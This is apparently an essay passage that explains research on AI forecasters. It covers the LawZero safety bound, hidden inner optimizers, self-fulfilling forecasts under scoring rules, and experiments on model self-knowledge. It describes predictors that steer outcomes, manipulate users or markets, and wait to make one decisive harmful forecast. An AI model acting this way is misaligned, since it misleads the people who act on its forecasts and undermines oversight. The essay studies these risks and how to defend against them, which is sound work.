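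Real questions are seldom so symmetric. Swapping a bank's survival with its collapse, for example, would change the probabilities of many other events. The strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which the team calls a critical caveat but does not analyse. The random-walk result also depends on a prior that treats all forecasts as equally likely. Consequence-invariance therefore rules out some kinds of steering exactly but does not constrain others.

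### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards consequences, it might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio's team calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail switched on, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event H by more than a set limit compared with permanent silence. The team then sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training penalty, so that each band holds predictors of similar quality. At every step of training,

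P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks start out random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one random predictor in a billion were dangerous in the worst band, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

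The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is reassuring only if there are good reasons to think the two factors are small. Nobody can compute either factor in practice. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio made an early version of this argument in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, claiming that predictors with goals fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

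The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm a hundred users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve a hundred replies to each of them, or ten thousand in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all of those mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper stresses that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

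Independence is the weak point, because a single false assumption can produce thousands of matching mistakes. A predictor that assumes its outputs have no effect on the world would estimate the added risk of every release as zero, so the guardrail would approve every forecast about every bank, however many panics the forecasts caused. The design requires training to cover safety questions, which would penalize such a predictor and push it into a worse band, but R_shell is the maximum over all the bands, including those full of poor predictors.

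An appendix to the paper gives a finer bound for each band:

P(dangerous in the band) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

Here K measures how far the features that training responds to happen to pick out dangerous predictors, and K₀ measures how far the random starting point favours them. N is the number of distinct patterns of harmful error. The number d is roughly the number of possible questions, which is astronomically large, and Ψ measures how unusual a harmful pattern is per question. The last term overwhelms the others unless Ψ is tiny. The team concedes that it could be tiny if harmful errors follow directions in which a network can change with little loss of accuracy. Ψ therefore depends on whether one false belief that barely reduces accuracy can produce as many harmful errors as ten thousand separate mistakes, and only experiments are likely to settle this.

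The team offers a simpler fallback to anyone who doubts that C_bad is small. With enough data and computation, Q approaches the exact posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But the posterior's safety is also an assumption. A thousand releases that each raised the log-odds of disaster by 0.01 might all pass the guardrail, yet if the increases added up, they would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

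### Hidden goals inside the network

An inner optimizer is a part of a trained network that runs its own search for ways to reach a goal, even though nobody programmed it to. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* raised an older version of this worry. One commenter paraphrased it as the claim that the model that best predicts the data is likely to pursue goals, because systems that do so are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The commenter was replying to someone who had objected that people build predictors by fitting them to past observations, not by putting an agent in a box and asking it to make its predictions come true.

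In LawZero's terms, this objection implies a large C_bad. Training can't favour a predictor for the effects of its outputs, but it does favour accuracy and coherence. If a scheming network were more accurate than an honest one, training would concentrate on schemers even though the effects of their outputs played no part in it.

Bengio's team replies that the bound does not depend on where a hidden goal comes from. To do harm, an inner optimizer must keep giving wrong answers to safety questions, and the penalty counts each one as an error. A separate component, the Explainer, also states in plain language the hidden facts behind a prediction, and the predictor assigns each fact a probability. An optimizer would have to either appear in these explanations or give answers that increasingly depart from them. The team accepts that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, so the explanations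 offer only partial protection.

The reply works best against slow campaigns of deception. Kosoy's imagined agent, which predicts correctly for years and then makes one forecast with irreversible effects, needs far less coordination. The definition of harm covers a single very large error as well as many small ones, but the argument from rarity relies mostly on cases with many errors, such as ten thousand. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to wait for an opportunity, but it could still recognise a decisive question from the wording.

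### Testing what training has done

Nobody can confirm that a predictor is consequence-invariant by watching its behavior. To show a violation, one must find a shuffle that moves the relevant events, and the team says the property is difficult to certify from outside. The team hopes that developers can build it into the training objective, but hasn't yet worked out exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

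An experiment could at least count against the bound. Developers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by penalty, and test them with adversarial questions. If many predictors within one narrow band of penalty were dangerous, R_shell could not be small. Finding none would prove little, because dangerous predictors may be too rare to appear in a sample.

Developers can also reintroduce feedback from a forecast's consequences without changing the code. If they retire a predictor because its forecasts upset an important client, then adjust the next one until clients are happier, they are selecting predictors for the effects of their forecasts. The rules forbid this within a training run, and the safety argument assumes that nobody shapes the data or the prior to bring about particular effects. A company under commercial pressure would find it hard to keep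 to these restrictions over many generations of predictors.

No experiment has yet tested the whole design. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), where it called the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposed experiments to check them. In late November 2026, LawZero's research list included a study of whether existing language models notice tampering with their internal activity, but no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that month that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions would be "scrappy" and that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to them, because they wouldn't meet all its conditions.

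There has been little outside discussion since July. *AI Safety* (2026), a September paper about assurance for whole AI systems, endorses consequence-invariant training as a way to build a more trustworthy supervisor, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls. It doesn't test whether the training would produce consequence invariance.

### An honest predictor inside an agent

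Anyone who can ask a predictor what each possible action would lead to can use it to build an agent. In the launch example, this takes only a few lines of code. A company that wants a 0.7 chance of success asks for the probability of success given do(answer = q), tries values of q until the reply is 0.7, and publishes that value of q, which is 0.8. The predictor's replies were all honest, but the company has used a false forecast to steer the retailers.

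Bengio accepts this and plans to use it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he described asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, then choosing actions based on the answers. LawZero holds that agency should be in code that people can inspect, while the predictor stays disinterested. The rules for the scaffold would require the company's search for 0.7 to appear as a written criterion, which helps only if there is an auditor to object to it. LawZero does not include deliberate misuse in its guarantee and expects to restrict access to the system.

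A well-meaning agent has a different problem, because its search over actions can also find harmful ones that the predictor wrongly judges safe. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that proposes ten thousand harmful plans will get about ten through. To address this, Bengio proposes training the part that generates actions together with the part that judges them, and rejecting actions when the judge's estimate is uncertain. Bengio expects the same kind of mathematics to cover this combined system, but the published theorem covers only a single predictor behind its guardrail. It does not cover two such predictors forecasting the same launch when each one's retailers read both forecasts.

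## Does rewarding accuracy reward changing the world?

LawZero forbids training from rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. Maxwell doubted that ordinary training would reward those effects anyway, while Finnveden thought that training on live forecasts would. All three want accurate forecasts, but they disagree about whether rewarding accuracy also rewards changing the world. That depends on whether a predictor can improve its score by influencing the world, and on whether the training process can detect the improvement.

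### The best-scoring forecast for the launch

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that honesty earns the best expected score, provided the forecast can't affect the outcome. Squared error is a simple example. A predictor that announces p pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the launch succeeds and p² if it fails. If the true chance of success is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

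The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome is. A forecaster normally cannot change the uncertainty, so the best it can do is announce q. But for the launch, q is 0.3 + 0.5p, so the forecast changes both terms.

| Forecast | True chance | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
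| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as the forecast rises, so the best-scoring report is 1.0. Retailers who receive that report will expect certain success, although their launches will fail one time in five. The report still scores better than the accurate forecast of 0.6. Researchers who study performative prediction call such a report performatively optimal, because no other forecast has a better expected score once its effects are included.

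If the retailers become more cautious and the reaction function drops to 0.2 + 0.5p, the total penalty becomes 0.2 + 0.1p. The best-scoring report is now 0, which lowers the true chance of success to 0.2. A small change in the retailers' caution has switched the predictor from promoting the launch to undermining it, but its average penalty is 0.20 in both cases. So this predictor passes the robustness test for steering, but it steers towards a predictable outcome, whether that is success or failure.

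*Underspecification of Oracle AI* extends the same reasoning to an extreme case: because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or controlled by a hostile AI. A product forecaster couldn't bring that about, but a more influential system with the same incentive would be a serious danger.

### When honesty is not the best policy

The same problem arises under other scoring rules. The statisticians Gneiting and Raftery showed that every proper scoring rule for two outcomes comes from a convex function G, where G(p) is the expected score of a forecaster who honestly announces p. If g is the slope of G, the expected score of announcing p for the launch is

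G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition that any best-scoring report between 0 and 1 must meet:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast would not affect the outcome, or if G is flat at that point. For squared error, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, so G is flat only at p = 0.5.

A weaker reaction leads to a smaller exaggeration. If the reaction function has a slope of 0.25 and a fixed point at 0.6, the best-scoring report is 0.65 and the true chance is 0.6125. With the original slope of 0.5, no forecast between 0 and 1 meets the condition, so the best report is at the end of the range.

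Developers usually train language models with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. Under this rule, the best report for the launch is about 0.82, while the true chance is about 0.71. The predictor no longer reports certainty, but its report is still 11 percentage points too high.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem altogether. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no effects. For any such rule and any number between 0 and 1, some mild reaction function has that number as its only fixed point, yet another forecast scores better. They also showed that such cases are typical. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth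 distribution, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point between 0 and 1 is zero.

When a forecast with two possible outcomes is scored by squared error, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance can't exceed half the steepest slope of the reaction function. For the launch, that limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. In simulations with straight-line reaction functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reached the limit for slopes up to 0.5. For example, with a slope of 0.25 and a fixed point at five-sixths, the best-scoring report is 100%, although the true chance is 87.5%.

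They also tried questions with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random reaction functions and solved 948 of them within a two-minute limit, measuring error as the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the fixed point, and a quarter of the reports were more than 0.138 from the truth. Random reaction functions may not resemble those of real markets, so these figures mainly show that large errors don't require unusual circumstances.

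### Repairing the scoring rule

The condition for the best report implies that a designer can reduce the error by choosing a rule that makes g(p)/g′(p) small everywhere. If g(p) is e^(Kp) for a large K, the ratio is always 1/K, and the best report for the launch becomes 0.6 + 1/K. With K at 50, the predictor announces 0.62 and the true chance is 0.61, which is close enough for most purposes. Oesterheld and colleagues used such rules to prove that, with two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, a designer can make the error as small as desired.

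The repaired rule is hard to use because it penalizes the same small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another. A network trained this way might barely learn to forecast launches with an even chance of success. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that any rule achieving similar accuracy must have stakes that vary exponentially.

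The repaired rule still favours some accurate forecasts over others. In the bank example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate if announced. If p is the chance of a run, the exponential rule scores the 90% forecast highest. A mirror image of the rule would favour 10%, which sounds better, but the designer would then be using the scoring rule to influence the chance of a run.

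Even this imperfect repair is impossible with three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some error remains in the worst case under every proper scoring rule, and that when the prediction's influence is weak, this error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Many real forecasts have more than two outcomes. A product launch can fail, do moderately well or sell out, and a language model predicts which of thousands of possible words comes next.

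### What an archive leaves undecided

These results apply to a predictor that already models its own influence and optimizes only for its score. Training on an archive of old questions need not produce such a predictor. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that the new predictor's forecasts changed none of the outcomes in such an archive. A predictor that reports its honest probabilities and one that calculates which report will score best therefore give identical answers throughout training. Their answers differ only after release, when people start acting on the forecasts.

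Suppose an event would have an 80% chance of happening if a predictor announced 80%, and a 30% chance if it announced 30%. The average squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.21, so a predictor that maximizes its expected score announces 80%. An honest predictor has no such reason to prefer either forecast, so something else has to determine which one it announces.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives one reason to expect honesty. An honest predictor and a score-maximizer must both estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximizer must then also calculate what to say. During training this extra step never changes the answer, so a process that favours simple programs should leave it out. The argument seems good for a network trained only on forecasts, but weaker for one that has already learned to pursue scores in other tasks, because it may already have the machinery for the extra step.

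A predictor that is accurate on an archive could also have longer-term aims. If it minimized its total error over its lifetime, it might try to discourage people from asking more questions. A predictor that maximized its total number of correct answers would instead benefit from being asked many easy questions. A predictor could also aim to be right in hindsight, and so look for ways to make a forecast come true after announcing it. One commenter thought a predictor would obviously treat each question separately by default. Rubi Hudson, who wrote the post with Johannes Treutlein, thought this more likely than not, but replied that nothing in the training encourages it and that nobody could yet test for it.

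### The two parts of the gradient

If developers train a predictor on the outcomes of its own published forecasts, the archive argument no longer applies, and the result depends on how the training works. A gradient shows how the penalty would change if the model changed slightly. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split this gradient in two. For the launch, the full gradient of the average penalty is

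2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The forecast term, 2(p − f(p)), is how the penalty changes when the forecast moves and the true chance stays fixed. The outcome term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), is how the penalty changes because the forecast shifts the true chance. The table shows how strongly each term pushes the forecast up or down.

| Current forecast | Push from the forecast term | Push from the outcome term | Total push |
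|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 up | none | 0.1 up |
| 0.6 | none | 0.1 up | 0.1 up |
| 0.8 | 0.2 down | 0.3 up | 0.1 up |
| 1.0 | 0.4 down | 0.5 up | 0.1 up |

Training stops at 0.6 with the forecast term alone and continues to 1.0 with both terms. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the same two ways to predict well, which they call learning and steering. For instance, a video platform can learn what its viewers like or push them towards tastes that suit the platform better.

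Ordinary gradient descent uses only the forecast term. For example, a training record might contain a forecast of 0.6 and a successful launch, stored as a 1. The program calculates how the penalty (1 − p)² changes with the forecast p. It treats the 1 as fixed because the record doesn't show how likely the launch would have been to succeed after a different forecast.

This remains true when the record is about the predictor's own published forecast. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson (2023) showed that the average update from live outcomes is exactly the forecast term. The update leaves out the rest of the gradient without anyone having to write a stop-gradient, an instruction that blocks part of a gradient. Under suitable conditions, the predictor converges to a fixed point rather than to the best-scoring report.

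Researchers who want the outcome term have to estimate it separately, and a team is unlikely to add that step to a forecaster by accident. Izzo and colleagues compare the data from several successive versions of a model to work out how the population responds to changes in it. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates the two parts separately and adds them.

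Some teams may add it on purpose, though. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the data they themselves bring about. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) points out that earlier reinforcement learning methods found stable policies, which fall short of the best achievable reward by a provable margin, and offers an algorithm that closes the gap. This is an improvement if the reward measures something people want. If the reward is forecasting accuracy, the best policy in the launch example is to announce 1.0.

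### Online and offline training

A predictor trained offline learns from a fixed dataset, while one trained online learns from what happens after it releases its own forecasts. Finnveden and Maxwell eventually traced much of their disagreement to this difference. Maxwell had offline training in mind, and Finnveden agreed that a predictor trained that way and then frozen would probably not look for self-fulfilling answers.

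Finnveden worried that a team might have its predictor forecast the future, wait for the results and compute the error, without noticing that this differs from training on old data. The predictor could now change the data used to grade it, and several answers might be correct. When Finnveden pointed out that gradient descent can also be used for reinforcement learning, Maxwell agreed and said that the original argument was about supervised learning, in which a model learns to match given answers.

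Maxwell was right that ordinary gradient descent ignores the outcome term of the gradient, even online. Finnveden was right that online training can lead to self-fulfilling forecasts, since the forecast term alone pulls the launch forecast to 0.6. But Finnveden also expected that rewarding a predictor for being right, as in reinforcement learning, would lead it to fixed points. Under squared error, this reward would usually lead it to a false forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict, which is worse than a fixed point.

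| How developers train the predictor | Where the launch forecast settles |
|---|---|
| Offline, on launches with no published forecast | 0.5 |
| Online, by ordinary gradient descent | 0.6 |
| Online, by rewarding forecasts with good scores | 1.0 |

### How the outcome term comes back

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a formula for the outcome term. The predictor varies its forecasts a little at random, observes the scores, and makes the forecasts that scored well more likely. If it sometimes forecasts 0.6 and sometimes 0.8, its average penalties are 0.24 and 0.22, so it shifts towards 0.8. It can do this without representing the retailers at all. Treutlein and Hudson note that learning a table of the average score for each possible forecast, then choosing the forecast with the best score, has the same result.

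The advantage may be hard to detect because individual outcomes are noisy. It would take about 850 launches at each forecast before the difference between 0.24 and 0.22 was twice its standard error. Few companies launch that many products, but a website that made a million such forecasts a day would have enough data within minutes. Reinforcement learning is therefore most likely to produce this behavior in systems that make many similar forecasts and get quick results.

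Choosing between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, can have the same effect even if every version came from ordinary gradient descent. Suppose one checkpoint forecasts 0.6 for the launch and another, through an accident of training, forecasts 0.8. On an archive of launches whose retailers had read a forecast of 0.6, the exaggerating checkpoint does worse, with an average penalty of 0.28 against the other's 0.24. In a live trial, where retailers respond to each checkpoint's own forecasts, it does better, with 0.22 against 0.24. A team that relied on the live trial would keep the exaggerating checkpoint, believing it to be the better forecaster. This is why the rules in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* forbid choosing checkpoints by their accuracy after release.

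Live trials can also mislead because the people sampled have already reacted to the model's predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what developers can infer about a whole population from such a sample. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the predictions come true while the wider population's reactions make them false. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A forecaster that does well with its existing retailers may therefore do badly with new ones.

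*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several other ways a predictor could come to use its influence, even if nobody ran a gradient through the outcome. The predictor might search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies might favour forecasters whose predictions come true. Or a predictor trained only on history might start to use its influence after learning that it has some.

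### An early experiment

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing only the training method could make a learner start influencing its own data. In their terms, a learner has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its performance, and the incentive is hidden if the learner acts as if it weren't there. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, so that the learner starts acting on it.

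In their simplest test, a learner guesses two random numbers in each round. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The learner can therefore make its later task easier by accepting a worse score now. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test by keeping their guesses near zero.

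The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed the test. Learners that happened to make the next round easier scored better and were copied more often, even though no learner's own gradient included that benefit.

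A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the learner half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should always defect. Ordinary learners almost always did, but populations of learners often learned to cooperate. This failure was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

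Even a single learner could fail. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation and appeared to earn a higher reward than it did. This result required rather special conditions, including an artificial memory of one bad outcome from defecting. Without them, the learner always learned to defect.

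Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first learner no longer gains an advantage over its rivals. Context swapping brought undesirable behaviour close to normal levels in both tests, although with ten learners and copying after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also eliminated the failures in Q-learning.

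Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good at its task before it can benefit from influencing people. Context swapping made little difference to how much users changed. The researchers thought it unsuitable here because the copies of the site become different over time, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another.

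These environments are tiny, and the researchers deliberately built in the opportunity for influence. They are still good evidence that adding an outer layer of selection can change what learners pursue, even if the score stays the same. Context swapping would not help with the launch, because the forecast changes its own outcome and the predictor benefits before anyone can move it to another market.

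### Later experiments and a different remedy

Hudson's remedy covers cases where a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. Two predictors compete, and each one's penalty is its own error minus its rival's. Suppose both forecast the launch and the retailers respond to the average of the two forecasts. The penalty for uncertainty is the same for both, so it cancels out, and neither predictor gains by making the outcome more predictable. If both forecast 0.6, neither can gain by changing its forecast, and this is true of no other pair of forecasts.

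Hudson tested this in a toy world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A small network predicted the outcome of each action, and a simulated user chose an action based on those predictions. The predictor can improve its expected score by manipulating that choice. For example, if one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, the second is easier to predict. By falsely predicting only a 20% chance for the first, the predictor can lead the user to pick the second.

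Hudson deliberately included the outcome term in the gradient. The network became more accurate about the actions the user chose, because it pushed the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Networks trained against a competitor did not develop this problem.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Removing the outcome term from the gradient reduced the manipulation. It fell faster and further under a version of competitive training in which one network produced two slightly different predictions. Hudson's proofs assume that the competing predictors have the same information, and the experiments only partly relax that assumption. Nobody knows how well the method would work for large models with real readers.

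In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a reinforcement learning agent traded in a simulated stock market and controlled a language model that wrote posts for other traders to read. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the mood of those posts. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to use published text to move a market, but it doesn't show that rewarding accuracy would have the same result, because the agent was rewarded for profit.

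Developers are already training language models to forecast real events. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes models that generate their own reasoning and forecasts for many questions, then learn from the outcomes. If nobody acts on these practice forecasts before the questions resolve, the forecasts can't affect the outcomes, so even reinforcement learning can't reward the model for influencing them. The risk arises when the training method rewards scores and the outcomes depend on the forecasts.

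### Can a model work out the trick for itself?

Developers can prevent that combination by waiting to read any forecast they will train on until its question has resolved. The outcome then can't depend on the forecast, so the outcome term is zero under any training method. In an online exchange about self-fulfilling predictions, one commenter suggested this as a form of careful credit assignment. Another replied that a superintelligent model could deduce that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, even if it had never encountered one in training.

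The second commenter imagined asking such a model to complete a piece of text. The model considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over, studied the model's weights, and filled the solar system with completions that would turn the model hostile if it read them. Almost all existing completions would then be of this kind, so the model outputs one, becomes hostile and makes the prediction come true. The first commenter found this far-fetched. Worries about AI agents seemed much more compelling to this commenter, who would gladly have exchanged them for worries like this one.

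The scenario is far-fetched, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A language model trained on text about bank runs has already learned that a forecast can cause what it predicts, and its training data may well have covered scoring rules too. A model that has learned to report its probabilities can still answer honestly despite having this information, but one that has learned to maximize its score could choose forecasts that help cause what they predict as soon as it has readers. Careful credit assignment stops training from rewarding influence directly, but it doesn't determine which of these behaviors the model learns.

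An experiment could help settle this. Researchers could train copies of a capable language model to forecast product launches in a simulated market. One group would learn only from forecasts that stayed hidden until the results were in. Another would learn by ordinary gradient descent from published forecasts, and a third by reinforcement learning on the scores of published forecasts. The researchers would then freeze all the models, tell them how retailers respond to forecasts, and ask how likely the next launch is to succeed, without mentioning a score.

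The test would use both reaction functions, 0.3 + 0.5p and 0.2 + 0.5p, with the chance of success without a forecast held at 0.5. A model that ignores its influence would forecast 0.5 both times. A model that accounts for its influence and gives the forecast that matches the resulting chance would forecast 0.6 for the first function and 0.4 for the second. A model that optimizes its squared-error score would forecast 1.0 and then 0, and one that optimizes for successful launches would forecast 1.0 both times. The researchers should also ask each model what would happen after various published forecasts, to check that a model that forecasts 0.5 can predict how the retailers would react.

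The group trained on hidden forecasts matters most, and the researchers would need to repeat the test with increasingly capable models. Krueger and colleagues used learners far too simple to work out by reasoning that they could steer outcomes, and so did Hudson. If capable models from this group kept answering honestly, that would be good evidence that hiding forecasts during training is enough to prevent steering. If their answers moved towards 1.0 and 0 as they became more capable, developers could not rely on this alone.

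## Do today's AI systems model themselves and their effects?

Today's language models contain a great deal of information about AI systems, and many detect when someone is testing them. Neither ability amounts to a self-model, so good experiments distinguish the three grades of self-knowledge: whether a model represents that AI systems exist, whether it represents itself as one, and whether it uses this information to choose an output.

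How developers trained the model also matters. A base model has only learned to predict text, so it is the closest existing thing to the predictors Byrnes and Maxwell had in mind. To turn it into an assistant or agent, developers first train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then usually train it to favour the kinds of answers graders rank higher (preference training) and use reinforcement learning on tasks. Most experiments on self-knowledge use finished assistants, so they provide only indirect evidence about a pure predictor.

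### Knowing about AI systems in general

A model that describes itself may really be describing AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine models from six labs and running three of them both with and without written reasoning. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, each covering many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition was an academic subject, and they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

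| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

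Removing mention of the model from the question did not worsen the results. The model's answers about itself matched its own behaviour (0.27) barely better than they matched that of other models (0.25).

Models may predict themselves poorly on some tests because they behave alike, leaving little that is specific to each one to predict. On the capability test, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. On tests of whether agents follow a policy, the figure was as high as 97%, and self-prediction was still poor. But those tests were also harder to predict because the model saw only the opening of a long interaction.

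Models reliably gave more flattering answers when asked about "you", putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a modest improvement.

Training on a lot of text about AI assistants should produce roughly these results. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

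### Predicting its own answers

The best-known evidence that a model can know something particular to itself comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model that has seen the same evidence. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on questions about its own replies, such as what the second letter would be or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. They also trained GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, on the same facts about Llama. Both models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

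Llama correctly predicted its own behavior 48.5% of the time on kinds of prompt left out of training, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, compared with Llama's 36.6% accuracy in predicting GPT-4o, so general ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other did. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

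In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Where the training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the network works out its next word in its middle layers and picks out the letter in later ones. If so, this is a small example of the reuse of prediction machinery that Hubinger expected. As one would expect, models could not predict the length of a long reply, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's doubts (76.5%) than Llama itself was (74.5%). A launch forecast is short enough to simulate in this way, but a model that writes several pages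 of reasoning before it gives a number probably can't predict that number.

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Afterwards, they showed no consistent improvement on most of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tasks by Laine and colleagues that measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The one task on which they improved closely resembled the training.

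Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is real. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two models of eight billion parameters, each trained on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's. In both cases, the other model did as well as the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite by a different method. It replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanation predicted the model's behaviour better, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. This is weaker evidence of introspection than it looks, because a model's explanation might reflect its habits of thought without being a report on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, calls the results on privileged access mixed.

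Training a model to predict its own behaviour also creates a loop similar to the one in the launch example. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before the training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

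### Describing habits that came from training

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reported that models can describe habits they acquired through fine-tuning, even if nobody trained them to describe themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) looked for the smallest change that would produce this effect. A single rank-1 adapter, which is about the simplest change anyone can add to a network's weights, was enough. A steering vector, which is a fixed pattern added to the network's internal activity, was also enough. The patterns were specific to each domain.

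A constant push of this kind could produce both a habit and a description of it without any general self-model. If fine-tuning made a forecaster optimistic about product launches, the same push might also make it call itself optimistic. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), earlier work found that the effect weakens when a habit appears only after some trigger. A forecaster that exaggerates only when it has readers would have a triggered habit, so asking it about the habit may not reveal much.

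### Noticing its own internal activity

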